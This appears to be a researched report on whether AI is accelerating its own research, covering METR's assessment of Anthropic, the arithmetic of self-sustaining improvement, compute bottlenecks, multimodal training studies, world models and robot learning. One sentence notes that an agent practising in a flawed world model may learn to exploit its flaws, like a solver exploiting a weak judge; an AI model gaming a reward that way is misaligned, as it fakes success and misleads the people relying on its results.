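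Outsiders can't check most of the argument. To avoid helping other developers, Anthropic used its right to remove confidential information and redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Although AI companies give METR free use of their models, it took no payment, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Its conclusions are therefore more credible than a company's own announcement. METR also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

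The result surprised people who follow the subject closely, which is one sign of a milestone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. On the same day as the assessment, METR published a review of Anthropic's August risk report. METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

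### How a laboratory can speed up without AI inventors

AI could double a company's pace of research without inventing a single good training method, because laboratories must test many ideas to find one that works. Suppose people propose all the ideas, one in 20 succeeds, and a team has time to test 20 a month. If agents write the code and supervise the experiments, the same team might test 40 and find, on average, two improvements a month instead of one.

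The studies also looked at different models. METR's assessment included unreleased ones, while Epoch AI's figures of 15% and 2% were for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, both since superseded. And a company doesn't need agents to work unaided. An engineer at Anthropic can reject a bad result the day it appears, whereas the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had to finish the whole project before the original researchers judged it.

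If this explanation is right and people keep supplying the ideas, agents will eventually be able to test ideas faster than people can come up with ones worth testing. After that, progress can speed up further only if AI gets better at proposing ideas or judging which are promising.

### Does the acceleration sustain itself?

Research can speed up once, or each speedup can lead to another, depending on how long each improvement takes compared with the one before.

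Capability has no natural unit, so it helps to start with training efficiency, which is how little computation a model needs to reach a given level. Cunningham and colleagues note that the computation needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen about 700-fold by 2026. Suppose efficiency doubles in 12 months, and each later doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the previous one. The next three take 9.6, 7.7 and 6.1 months. However many there are, all of them fit within

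12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months.

If each doubling instead takes 1.2 times as long, efficiency keeps growing, but ever more slowly.

| Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for five doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 times | 40 months | 54 months |
| The same | 60 months | 120 months |
| 1.2 times | 89 months | 312 months |

Training and testing a model take time, so no real laboratory could complete endless doublings in five years, and the ratio would eventually have to rise. A few years at 0.8 would still produce an enormous change, but a ratio only moderately higher would spread the same progress over decades.

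The ratio depends on how much research speeds up between doublings. Going from 1 to 2 takes one unit of improvement and going from 2 to 4 takes two, so the second doubling is quicker only if research has become more than twice as productive. The ratio is 2/2.5, or 0.8, if research produces improvements 2.5 times as fast, and 1.2 if it produces them 1.67 times as fast.

More efficient training can raise research productivity by producing more capable models, which then do more of the research. But the easiest discoveries tend to come first. In a July 2026 note published by METR, two members of Cunningham's team called the effect of better models on the rate of discovery the most uncertain part of this feedback loop.

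Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation of whether AI's acceleration of research could sustain itself with a fixed number of people and chips. Training efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so effort has had to double for every doubling of efficiency. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the acceleration to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would have to double research productivity, or raise it by about 15% per point. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, the team estimates that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, 4.5 points raise productivity by only about half, so progress would slow unless companies kept adding people and chips.

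The 9% could easily be wrong, because it relies on the kind of self-reporting that METR has criticised. The figure also seems to be rising. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham's team published its estimate in September, before METR's assessment of Anthropic, and did not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

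In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that because of that assessment, he now expects AI to take over all AI research much sooner. He is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating until it reached superintelligence, because there might still be too little computing power for the experiments.

### What could stop the loop

In *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears* (2014), the writer Ramez Naam made a sceptical argument that still applies. He pointed out that Intel already used its own processors, along with tens of thousands of people, to design better processors, and that this had not led to runaway improvement. He also thought each step up in intelligence might be much harder than the one before, which would push the ratio above 1.

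The history of chip-making gives Naam's argument some support. Economists have found that steady progress in semiconductors took an ever-growing research effort. But better chips never replaced the engineers who designed them, so the number of engineers limited how quickly better chips could lead to further improvements. A language model that does an engineer's work adds to the workforce every time somebody runs another copy. Whether this answers Naam's argument depends on how much of the work the model can do, and the evidence is weakest that it can choose research questions.

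Computing power for experiments may limit research more than the number of researchers does. If a laboratory has ten times as many researchers but the same number of chips, most of the researchers will have to wait to run their experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to try to measure how far extra researchers can make up for scarce computing power. Their two models gave conflicting results. In one, researchers and computing power could largely replace each other. In the other, which took account of the growing size of leading models, adding either helped little without adding the other. A shortage of computing power could still prevent a later doubling of the pace, but Davidson argues that METR's finding of a doubled pace rules out the most pessimistic version of the bottleneck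 argument, since the shortage did not prevent the first doubling.

Progress could also speed up briefly and then slow, because AI improves only some parts of training. Suppose training has two necessary steps that each cost $50 million. If AI makes one of them ten times cheaper, the total falls from $100 million to $55 million. Making that step free would save only another $5 million. Some parts can also improve only so much. Software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

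METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. This counts against the limits taking effect very soon, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

Fast progress does not by itself reveal whether the loop is self-sustaining. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, compares the strength of the feedback with the growing difficulty of research:

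R = share of the gain that reaches the next model × gain in research productivity / growth in difficulty

R works like the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. If R is above 1, the effect of an improvement grows from one generation of models to the next, and if it is below 1, the effect fades. Even with R below 1, a company can make rapid progress by buying more chips and hiring more people. R can pass 1 without anyone noticing, because the effect is small at first. Measuring R would require data on how much each generation of models speeds up work on the next, which a single graph of test scores can't provide.

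In Burtsev's model, there is also a limit to how fast an explosion could be. If R is 1.5 and a new generation takes six months, the effect of an improvement can grow by at most half every six months, however many researchers there are. Several companies can pass the threshold together even if none does so alone. For example, if each of two companies has an R of 0.7 from its own discoveries and gains another 0.4 from the other's, the combined R is 1.1.

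Even a self-sustaining loop might not lead to superintelligence, because the abilities that speed up AI research may not be the ones that matter elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from "broad" capabilities, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow capabilities have to improve for the loop to continue. A company could train models ever more efficiently on programming problems without making them much better at running a hospital, because more efficient training doesn't supply the missing data on how hospitals work. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three of its measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much in fields where answers are harder to check.

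## What images and sound add to a language model

Nearly all the work described so far, from the Riemann proof to the automated training runs, took place in text and code, but IBM and TechTarget list multisensory AI among the things a superintelligence would need. In 2026 most leading models accept pictures, and some also accept sound and video. Accepting pictures lets a model do more, such as read an X-ray or find a button on a screen. But training on pictures and sound would count as a milestone only if it improved a model's learning in fields that involve neither.

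### How pictures, sound and video become tokens

A language model works on lists of numbers. Each token in its vocabulary has its own list, which the model looks up when the token appears in a text. To let the model process a picture, developers have to turn the picture into lists of the same length.

Language models that accept images usually cut each picture into square patches. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, gives 14 rows of 14 patches, or 196. Each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, so a patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The model multiplies these by a learned table of weights to get a list of numbers as long as the one it uses for a text token, then treats the patch as one more token. The 196 patches take up as much of the input as about 150 English words.

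Many models then learn by predicting only the text around the picture. If the caption is "a heron beside a canal", the loss falls when the model uses the image patches to predict "heron". Other models also learn to generate pictures.

Processing a picture in more detail takes more computation. A picture of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels needs 4,096 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, so developers often shrink large pictures or use bigger patches, which can make small print unreadable.

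Software first turns sound into a spectrogram, a chart of how loud each pitch is at each moment, and cuts it into short slices of time. Google's documentation for its Gemini models has given a rate of 32 tokens for each second of sound. A transcript of ordinary speech would need roughly a tenth as many, but it would lose the tone of voice, which the sound tokens preserve.

Language models mostly receive video as a series of still pictures. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, trained models on one frame per second and encoded each frame separately. At 256 tokens a frame, a common figure, a minute of video takes 15,360 tokens, and the model can still miss a handclap that falls between two frames.

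### Learning from captions

The numbers in a patch describe colours, not objects, so many systems pass the patches through a vision encoder, a separate network that has already learned to recognise what pictures show. OpenAI's CLIP, published in 2021, popularised a way of training these encoders called contrastive training. OpenAI collected 400 million pictures with captions from the internet and trained two networks together, one for pictures and one for captions. Training makes the outputs for a picture and its own caption more alike, and the outputs for mismatched pairs less alike.

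Suppose a batch contains N pairs. The similarity between picture i and caption j is s_ij, and τ is a learned number that controls how much small differences in similarity matter. The loss for picture i is:

loss_i = −log [ exp(s_ii/τ) / (exp(s_i1/τ) + ... + exp(s_iN/τ)) ]

The fraction is the probability of choosing the right caption out of N. The training program also calculates the loss for choosing the right picture for each caption, then averages the two losses. In a batch with one dog picture and one cat picture, the dog picture's scores after division by τ might be 3 with its own caption and 1 with the cat's. The probability of choosing the right caption is then 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. If both captions scored the same, the loss would be 0.69.

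This method needs no hand-made labels, but it rewards the network only for details that distinguish a caption from the others in its batch. If no other caption mentions a dog and a cat, the network can match the image to its caption without learning which animal is on the left. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026), this weakness appeared when researchers added vision to an already trained language model. A ready-made contrastive encoder did worse than a new encoder trained alongside the language model, mostly on charts, printed text and questions about visual detail. The two encoders did equally well when the language model was also trained from scratch.

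### Adding sight late or training on everything from the start

Adding an encoder to a finished language model takes little computation, because it reuses training that has already been done. The alternative is to train one network on text and pictures from the beginning. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models from scratch, some with a separate encoder and some without, and found that the encoder gave no advantage. Ten times the computation cut the loss by about 11% in both kinds, and the models without an encoder needed fewer parameters and trained faster.

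In earlier studies, text-only models improved with size at almost the same rate as models trained with images. The comparison is rough because the losses were measured on different data, but it gives no evidence that images make a model improve faster as it grows.

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), from Meta and the University of Oxford, tests whether it matters when a model starts training on visual data. Each model trained on a trillion tokens in total. Some got visual data from the start, while others first trained on up to 800 billion tokens of text alone. The later the visual data arrived, the worse the models did on most visual tasks. This is partly because they got less of it. A model that began with 800 billion tokens of text got only a fifth as much visual data as one that had it from the start.

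A second experiment removed that difference by giving every model the same 200-billion-token stage of mixed training. The more text a model had been trained on before this stage, the less it attended to the picture. The researchers call this "vision laziness". A model that already predicts text well can often guess an answer from the question alone, so training does little to teach it to use the picture.

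### The grounding argument

Tong and colleagues argue for adding sight to language models because text is a human summary of reality that leaves out much of its physics and geometry. They compare models trained only on text to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who know the world only from shadows on a wall. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made a similar argument in 1990. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary would go from one string of symbols to another without learning what any of them means. On this view, a model's words have no meaning without some connection to the senses.

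The argument is hard to test without an example of something a model without senses can't do. Drawing seems a poor example. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (Han, Tong and colleagues, 2025) cites language models that had never processed an image but could write code to draw complex two- and three-dimensional scenes. Vision models trained on these pictures then worked on real photographs.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, put numbers on the argument in 2024. He estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours. Each eye's optic nerve has about a million fibres, and he assumed that each fibre carries 10 bytes per second:

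16,000 × 3,600 seconds × 2 million fibres × 10 bytes = 1.15 × 10^15 bytes

LeCun assumed that a language model is trained on 10 trillion tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes. By these figures, the child has taken in about 58 times as much data as the model, though LeCun gave the ratio as 50.

The result depends heavily on the figure of 10 bytes per fibre. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues recorded signals from guinea pig retinas and estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits per second, or a little over 1 byte per fibre each second. LeCun used 1 byte in later lectures. Training sets for language models have also grown since then, reaching 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3. The table shows the ratio of the child's data to the model's under each assumption.

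| Data per nerve fibre | Compared with 10 trillion tokens | Compared with 36 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bytes per second | 58 times | 16 times |
| 1 byte per second | 5.8 times | 1.6 times |

With the lower rate and the larger body of text, the child's advantage almost disappears. But bytes are a poor measure of what anyone can learn. By LeCun's original figures, an hour of staring at a blank wall delivers 72 gigabytes, more than the entire text of the English Wikipedia. LeCun replies that repetition is useful because a learner can only discover regularities in data that is partly predictable. That is a fair point, but it also means that more bytes don't by themselves show that there is more to learn from vision.

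*EgoBabyVLM* (2026) describes models trained on video from cameras worn by young children. These models are worse at matching words to images than models trained on pictures from the web, and the project challenges researchers to close the gap without changing the data. If they succeed, that would suggest children's advantage comes more from a better learning method than from more data. Children can also choose what to look at or pick up, which a model trained on recordings can't do.

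### What people blind from birth know

People blind from birth receive none of the visual data in LeCun's calculation. If that data were the main source of human understanding, they would understand far less than sighted people do.

In a 2019 study, the neuroscientist Marina Bedny and colleagues tested this with concepts that seem to depend on sight. They asked blind and sighted adults to judge how similar pairs of verbs were in meaning. Blind participants distinguished glancing from staring, and sparkling from glowing, much as sighted participants did.

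In another study that year, Bedny's laboratory asked blind and sighted people about the appearance of animals. The two groups agreed with each other more about size and shape than about colour. If blind people learned about appearance by remembering descriptions, we would expect the most agreement about colour, because it is the easiest of these features to put into words. The researchers concluded that blind people often work out what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. In 2021 the laboratory reported that blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to know an object's usual colour. But they were just as good at predicting which kinds of object have a consistent colour, such as stop signs, and which vary, such as cars.

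These studies show that people can have a rich understanding of the world, including its visible side, without sight. But blind people can still touch, hear and move around, and a text-only model can't, so the studies don't show that a mind could do without senses altogether. Colour gives the closest comparison with a text-only model because no other sense detects it. Blind people must learn about colour through language and reasoning, and they have a good grasp of how it works but gaps in their knowledge of particular facts.

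### Do pictures improve abilities that don't involve them?

In 2023 Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues at Meta trained more than 250 models on seven types of data, including text, pictures, speech and computer code. They described the loss on a mixture of two types like this:

loss = average of the two separate losses − C + A/N^α + B/D^β

C is the maximum benefit that the two types of data can give each other. The last two terms describe their competition for space in the network, and this competition shrinks as the number of parameters (N) and the amount of data (D) increase. Mixing data can therefore hurt small models even when it would help larger ones. A model with 30 billion parameters, trained on speech and text together, beat separate models trained on each. But the formula averages the two losses, so an improvement could come entirely from better predictions of speech, which would not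 be evidence of better reasoning in text.

The BabyLM challenge, in which models train on little text, added a track in 2024 for models that also learned from pictures, to test whether this improved their language. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that three teams entered eight models in the track and that none beat the organisers' baseline models. On text-only tests, the best entries with pictures averaged 61.3, compared with 75.7 for the best entry without them. The pictures may not explain the whole gap, because the models also differed in design, and *Looking to Learn* (2025) found that some of the tests suited the training material badly. Even so, the track did not show the clear gain that the grounding argument might lead one to expect. The organisers have since dropped it, according to *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026), and *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026)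 announced a new multilingual track.

In *Loop Before You Leap* (2026), small models trained with pictures briefly led text-only models, then fell behind. The pictures may not have caused this. The researchers also trained models on the same altered text without pictures, and the results suggested that much of the harm came from the change in the text and how the training program presented it.

Tong and colleagues, including LeCun, saw something similar in much larger experiments. They trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text, and others on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of visual data. Models trained with uncaptioned video predicted ordinary web text about as well as the text-only model, or slightly better. Adding captioned pictures made predictions worse, probably because captions are an unusual kind of writing. On a second collection of text, less like the training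 data, every model trained with visual data did slightly worse than the text-only model.

In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained every model on 250 billion tokens of text and added up to 75 billion tokens of pictures and accompanying text. Average scores on 16 text tests hardly changed. From their fitted curves, they estimated that a model with the most visual data needed 16.9% more total computation than a text-only model to predict text equally well.

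*More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, reports the cleanest ablation. To separate the effect of the pictures from that of the words around them, the group trained pairs of models on identical text, including the captions. One model in each pair received the pictures, and the other received blank padding of the same length. The group did this at six model sizes, the largest using 3 billion parameters per token.

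Training with pictures made almost no difference to how well the models predicted ordinary text. The average difference in loss was 0.006%, and average scores on 15 tests of knowledge, mathematics, logic and programming were close. But the models trained with pictures did better on text-only questions about spatial reasoning, such as following a route or planning how to stack blocks. The largest scored 44.25% on these questions, compared with 39.87% for its counterpart trained without pictures. On puzzles with 5 to 12 blocks, the model trained with pictures solved 64 of 385 and the other solved 50.

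This is evidence that sight can improve an ability other than seeing, but the benefit is narrow and uneven. It was 3.6 points for the second-smallest model and about 1.2 for the two sizes just below the largest. The team did not show that the benefit would recur if training began from different random connections. Most of the ability came without pictures, since the score rose by 25 points from the smallest size to the largest even without them, compared with 29 points when pictures were included.

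Any second task can change how a network learns, even if it provides no useful information about the world. The Meta and Oxford experiments show this with models that learned to predict text and generate various kinds of images at the same time. The table compares these models with one that learned from the same amount of text alone, using perplexity, which is another way of expressing the loss. A perplexity of 13 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens, so a negative change is an improvement.

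| Images the model learned to generate | Change in perplexity on text |
|---|---|
| Plain coloured backgrounds | −0.211 |
| Random noise | −0.183 |
| Video | +0.052 |
| Photographs | +0.075 |

Training on blank images improved the network's language performance, while training on photographs slightly harmed it. The blank images can't have taught the network about the world. The researchers suggest that different kinds of data help each other in a shared network until the visual task becomes hard enough to compete with text for capacity. The benefit also depended on the network's design, since even plain backgrounds worsened perplexity by 0.272 when text and images shared every part of it.

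Tong and colleagues argue that because video is practically endless, vision should supply the next gains as text runs short. That may work for abilities that depend on vision. But in Wu and colleagues' ablation, pictures did almost nothing to improve the prediction of text, so they are a poor substitute for text on subjects such as contract law. Vision also needs a great deal of data itself. Tong and colleagues estimate that in one common design, the ideal ratio of visual data to text is 51 times as high for a model with 1 trillion parameters as for one with 1 billion. The ratio grows less in a design that activates only part of the network for each token.

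All these models are far smaller than the leading ones of 2026, and larger models may benefit more. The tests also leave out abilities that depend on vision. For instance, a model that can look at a chart it has just drawn can notice that the labels overlap, a check it couldn't make from text alone. Vision can therefore provide part of the judgement a model needs to teach itself, but only for work whose faults are visible.

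### Text helps vision more than vision helps text

Training on text helps a model with images more than training on images helps it with language. Han and colleagues trained models on text alone, varying the text, then attached a vision encoder to each and gave them all the same fairly small amount of training on images. They then tested the models on questions about images. Because only the earlier text differed, any difference in the scores had to come from that text.

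A little text describing visible things was important, but adding more soon stopped helping. Text full of reasoning, such as code, mathematics and science, kept raising the scores until it made up about 75% of the total. The best overall mixture tested had 60% reasoning and 15% visual description. The differences were modest, with average scores ranging from 30.7% to 32.7% across the mixtures.

The study also found that training on text helped with some visual tasks more than others. Reasoning about an image depended mainly on the earlier training on text, while recognising objects and reading printed text depended more on the encoder and the training with pictures. Ordinary text also helped in an experiment by Tong and colleagues, in which a model trained on 20 billion tokens of questions about images and 80 billion tokens of ordinary text did better on such questions than one trained on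 100 billion tokens of the questions alone.

Knowledge doesn't always transfer, even between two visual tasks. The Meta and Oxford researchers built simple scenes of coloured shapes and removed one colour, such as yellow, from all the examples they used to teach a model to answer questions. The model still learned to draw yellow objects, but it could not answer questions about them. Once the researchers restored the missing examples, it learned to answer those questions faster than usual.

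### Do text and image models end up with the same picture of the world?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a possible explanation for why training on text might prepare a model to process images. According to the hypothesis, as models improve, those trained on text and those trained on images come to represent the world in the same way, because both kinds of data come from the same reality. If this were fully true, a model could learn the same representation from enough text alone, and images would be helpful but not necessary.

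One test of the idea uses captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, a vision model finds the ten most similar pictures in the collection, and a language model finds the ten captions most similar to that picture's caption. The score is the fraction of pictures in the first list whose captions appear in the second. If a photograph of a heron and its caption have three neighbours in common, the score is 0.3.

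Better language models agreed more closely with vision models, but the highest average score was only about 0.16. Chance would give about 0.01 with roughly a thousand pairs, so the agreement is real but far from complete. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a genuine difference. The test is also fairly easy when the collection is small. If it contains only a few birds, two models can agree about a heron's neighbours just by grouping birds together.

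Some agreement between vision and language models can also arise by chance, because researchers compare many layers of one network with many layers of another and keep the best match. To correct for this, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) compares the scores of 204 pairs of models with the scores the same pairs get when the captions are shuffled. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) finds that what the models share reflects fine distinctions in human judgements, so the overlap is probably not just a result of how it is measured.

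*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) gives conditions under which models trained on two kinds of data must learn the same representation, apart from a rotation. Both kinds of data must describe the same world, and the examples that each model learns to treat as alike must match the same states of that world. Ordinary captions and pictures meet these conditions only loosely. "A dog on a beach" fits millions of photographs that differ in the breed, the weather and the dog's pose, and a model that reads only the caption cannot tell which one it describes.

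### Answering without looking

Models have often failed visual tests that people find trivial. In 2024 researchers gave four leading models simple tasks, such as counting the points where two lines crossed and saying whether two circles overlapped, and the models averaged less than 60%. In January 2026 Gemini 3 Pro scored about 50% on BabyVision, a harder set of basic visual puzzles, compared with 94% for adults. These results show that a model can be excellent at mathematics and still do badly on basic visual tasks, but Google has since released several stronger models, so the scores don't describe the best systems of late 2026.

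Other tests make models look better at seeing than they are. In *MIRAGE* (2026), researchers removed the images from standard visual tests, and models often described a picture that wasn't there and based their reasoning on it. The paper's "mirage score" is a model's accuracy without the images divided by its accuracy with them. A model that gets 60% without the images and 80% with them scores 0.75, so three-quarters of its apparent visual ability could come from the wording of the questions, general knowledge or guesswork.

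*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that at least one of five models answered correctly without the image on 46.1% of questions from ten fields. Guessing could explain this figure, because if the questions offered four choices, at least one of five independent guessers would be right 76% of the time. The gain from restoring the image is more informative, and it ranged from 77.3 percentage points in one field to 1.2 in another, where the test can hardly have measured sight.

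More training of the same kind won't necessarily correct this. If a model can predict the right answers almost as well without the picture, minimizing the loss does little to make it use the picture, however many examples it is trained on. A higher score on a visual test may then only mean that the model has become better at guessing what the picture shows without using it.

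## Learning from video and physical action

A model trained on a million videos of people opening doors only receives data, while a robot that pushes a door, finds it locked and tries the key learns by acting. In recordings, umbrellas go up when it rains, so a model that only watches can use umbrellas to predict rain without learning that opening one doesn't cause rain. A robot could learn this by opening an umbrella on a dry day and seeing that no rain follows.

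Physical action might also supply the hardest part of self-teaching for language models, which is a reliable way to judge attempts. When a robot tries to open a door, the door opens or stays shut, and nobody has to provide the correct answer. But someone still has to decide which results count as success. A robot's camera can record the exact shape of a shirt on a table without establishing whether that shape counts as folded.

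### The argument for learning from experience

David Silver helped create AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that imitating people can't take AI far beyond what people already know, because undiscovered theorems and medicines aren't in the training data. They want agents to generate their own data by acting, so that the data improves as the agents do. These agents would learn continuously for months or years and plan by predicting the consequences of their actions.

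Its rewards would come from those consequences. Suppose a model invents a cake recipe. If an expert scores the recipe just by reading it, training can never reward a good recipe that the expert wrongly dismisses. Training can reward that recipe if people bake the cake and report how it tasted. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps walked.

Measurements like these are easy to improve in the wrong way. A drug that slows the heart would improve one of them without making anyone fitter. Silver and Sutton propose using users' satisfaction to correct the reward over time. Their agents would therefore still depend on people, but would need much less data from them than language models do.

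Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated another 100 million by interacting with a proof checker. It has no camera or body. Silver and Sutton also count running code and operating a computer as experience, so their argument supports the idea that an AI needs to act much more than the idea that it needs senses or limbs.

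### Sutton's objections to language models

Sutton was more critical in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that language models learn what a person would say, not what will happen. In his view, nothing in a conversation defines the right answer to a user, and the model doesn't change when the user's reply is unexpected. He argued that without a goal, a model can't learn which answers are better or worse.

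Patel replied that reinforcement learning already gives models goals, such as solving an Olympiad problem. Sutton accepted this for mathematics but considered it a special case. A mathematician can compute the consequences of assumptions, he argued, while the consequences of actions in the physical world "have to be learned". The proofs of 2026 therefore don't refute him. OpenAI's protein experiment is a better test, because researchers had to find out in a laboratory which designs worked, but the model did not keep learning from the results.

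Patel's strongest point was that a model trained to imitate human writing will get some answers right, which reinforcement learning needs to get started. Sutton answered that researchers who start from human knowledge tend to get locked into it and lose to those who rely on experience and computation, though he called his explanation speculative. AlphaZero fits this pattern because it used no human games, but AlphaProof started with human proofs, which fits Patel's view better.

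They also disagreed about how people learn. Sutton pointed out that infants wave their hands about with no example to copy, and that squirrels learn without schooling. Patel described hunting seals in the Arctic, a skill with so many steps that nobody could work it all out alone, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed, but considered copying a small addition to trial and error. It is a large addition if the aim is superintelligence, because Bostrom's definition includes scientific creativity, which squirrels lack.

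Sutton's complaint that deployed models don't keep learning is harder to dismiss. One commenter on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* replies that a whole system could learn continually even if the language model inside it didn't. Kokotajlo makes a similar argument about files and regular retraining, but neither offers a working example of such a system learning a new profession.

### How a world model plans

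A world model predicts how a scene will change, often in response to an action. Sutton finds this kind of prediction missing from language models. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) shows how the world model of that name, developed at Meta with LeCun, can control a robot arm.

The system first learns to encode video. It cuts a clip into small blocks, hides some of them and turns the rest into lists of numbers. It learns to predict the lists that stand for the hidden blocks. Because it predicts these lists instead of pixels, it can ignore the position of every blade of grass and keep the path of a ball rolling across the lawn. The encoder could make prediction trivial by giving every block the same list. To prevent this, a slowly changing copy of the encoder produces the lists the system must predict. This stage used more than a million hours of internet video, with no record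 of what anyone in the videos intended.

The encoder then stays fixed while a second network learns the effects of actions from less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm under human control. Seven numbers describe each action: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. The network predicts the encoding of the next frame from the encoding of the current frame, the arm's position and an action.

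To set a task, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result. The system encodes the photograph and scores possible actions:

distance(a) = |predicted encoding after action a − encoding of the goal|

The system draws 800 random actions, predicts where each would lead and keeps the ones that come closest to the goal. Then it draws 800 more that resemble those and repeats the process. After ten rounds, or about 8,000 simulated actions, the arm makes one movement of at most about 13 centimetres. The camera then takes another picture and planning starts again.

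Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories absent from its training data. They compared it with Octo, a model trained to imitate recorded robot movements. Each figure in the table is the average of 20 trials, so small differences may be due to chance.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to a given place | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
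| Pick up a cup and put it elsewhere | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and put it elsewhere | 10% | 65% |

Planning each movement took 16 seconds, so planning all 18 movements allowed in a pick-and-place task would take nearly five minutes. Cosmos, a world model that generates video, needed four minutes for each movement and never completed the task.

People did some of the planning. For the pick-and-place tasks, they supplied three photographs as goals, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in its final position. Without the intermediate goals, the system would have had to plan much further ahead, and small errors in its predictions build up with every predicted step. The number of possible plans also multiplies with each movement. With only ten options per movement, there are a billion billion plans of 18 movements. The team also had to try several camera positions before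 finding one that worked.

V-JEPA 2 is good evidence that a model can learn most of what it needs to control a robot arm by watching video, since it trained on at least 16,000 times as much ordinary video as robot video. But it didn't learn from its attempts in the laboratory. If the arm dropped a cup, the network's connections didn't change, so it was as likely to drop the next one.

### Practising inside a learned model

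An agent can also practice inside a world model. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learned this way to mine diamonds in the video game Minecraft, without playing the game itself during training. Finding a diamond involves making a series of tools and takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

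From 2,541 hours of recorded human play, Dreamer 4 learned to predict the next frame after each action, to imitate the players, and to recognise rewards using labels for events such as crafting a tool. It then trained on its own predictions with reinforcement learning. Its world model predicted what would follow from the agent's actions, and the learned reward model scored the results. A penalty kept the agent's behaviour close to human play.

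In 1,000 hour-long games, the agent made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time, made an iron one 29% of the time and found a diamond in seven games (0.7%). An agent built on Gemma 3, a Google model that had trained on far more text and images, made an iron pickaxe 11% of the time. Imagined practice helped most with the hardest steps. But people had defined the 20 tasks the agent practised, and during the test it followed a fixed list to decide which to attempt next.

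In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), an earlier version of Dreamer found diamonds in Minecraft by playing, with no human examples, after up to 100 million steps of trial and error. At Minecraft's 20 steps a second, 100 million steps is about 58 days of continuous play. A computer can run many games at once and restart one after a fatal fall. Hafner and colleagues wanted to train on recordings because a partly trained robot can't safely learn by trial and error.

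Imagined practice is limited by the data used to train the world model. Minecraft's two other dimensions, the Nether and the End, look nothing like its ordinary landscape, and a model trained only on that landscape made poor predictions about the Nether. When the training also included video of both dimensions, but no record of the players' actions there, the model could apply what it had learned about the controls in the ordinary landscape. It gained 76 to 80% of the accuracy that full records of the actions would have added.

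The agent's skill did not extend to other games or to robots. Hafner and colleagues trained a separate version of the world model on robot video, and people could use it to control a simulated robot arm, but that version had to learn its physics from the new recordings. The Minecraft model's memory covered only 9.6 seconds of play, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason. An agent that practises for long in a flawed model may learn to exploit the flaws, much as a solver learns to exploit a weak judge's mistakes.

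### General-purpose robots in 2026

Most leading robot models are language models that have learned to output movements. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces the approach to Google's RT-2, released in 2023. RT-2 received a camera image and an instruction, then output a few numbers for the position, angle and grip of the robot's hand. The arm moved a few inches, and the cycle repeated. Told to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift, the robot pushed it to a photograph of the singer, who had never appeared in its robot data. The model had learned about her from the internet, and had learned how to move from more than 130,000 demonstrations in which people controlled 13 robots over 17 months.

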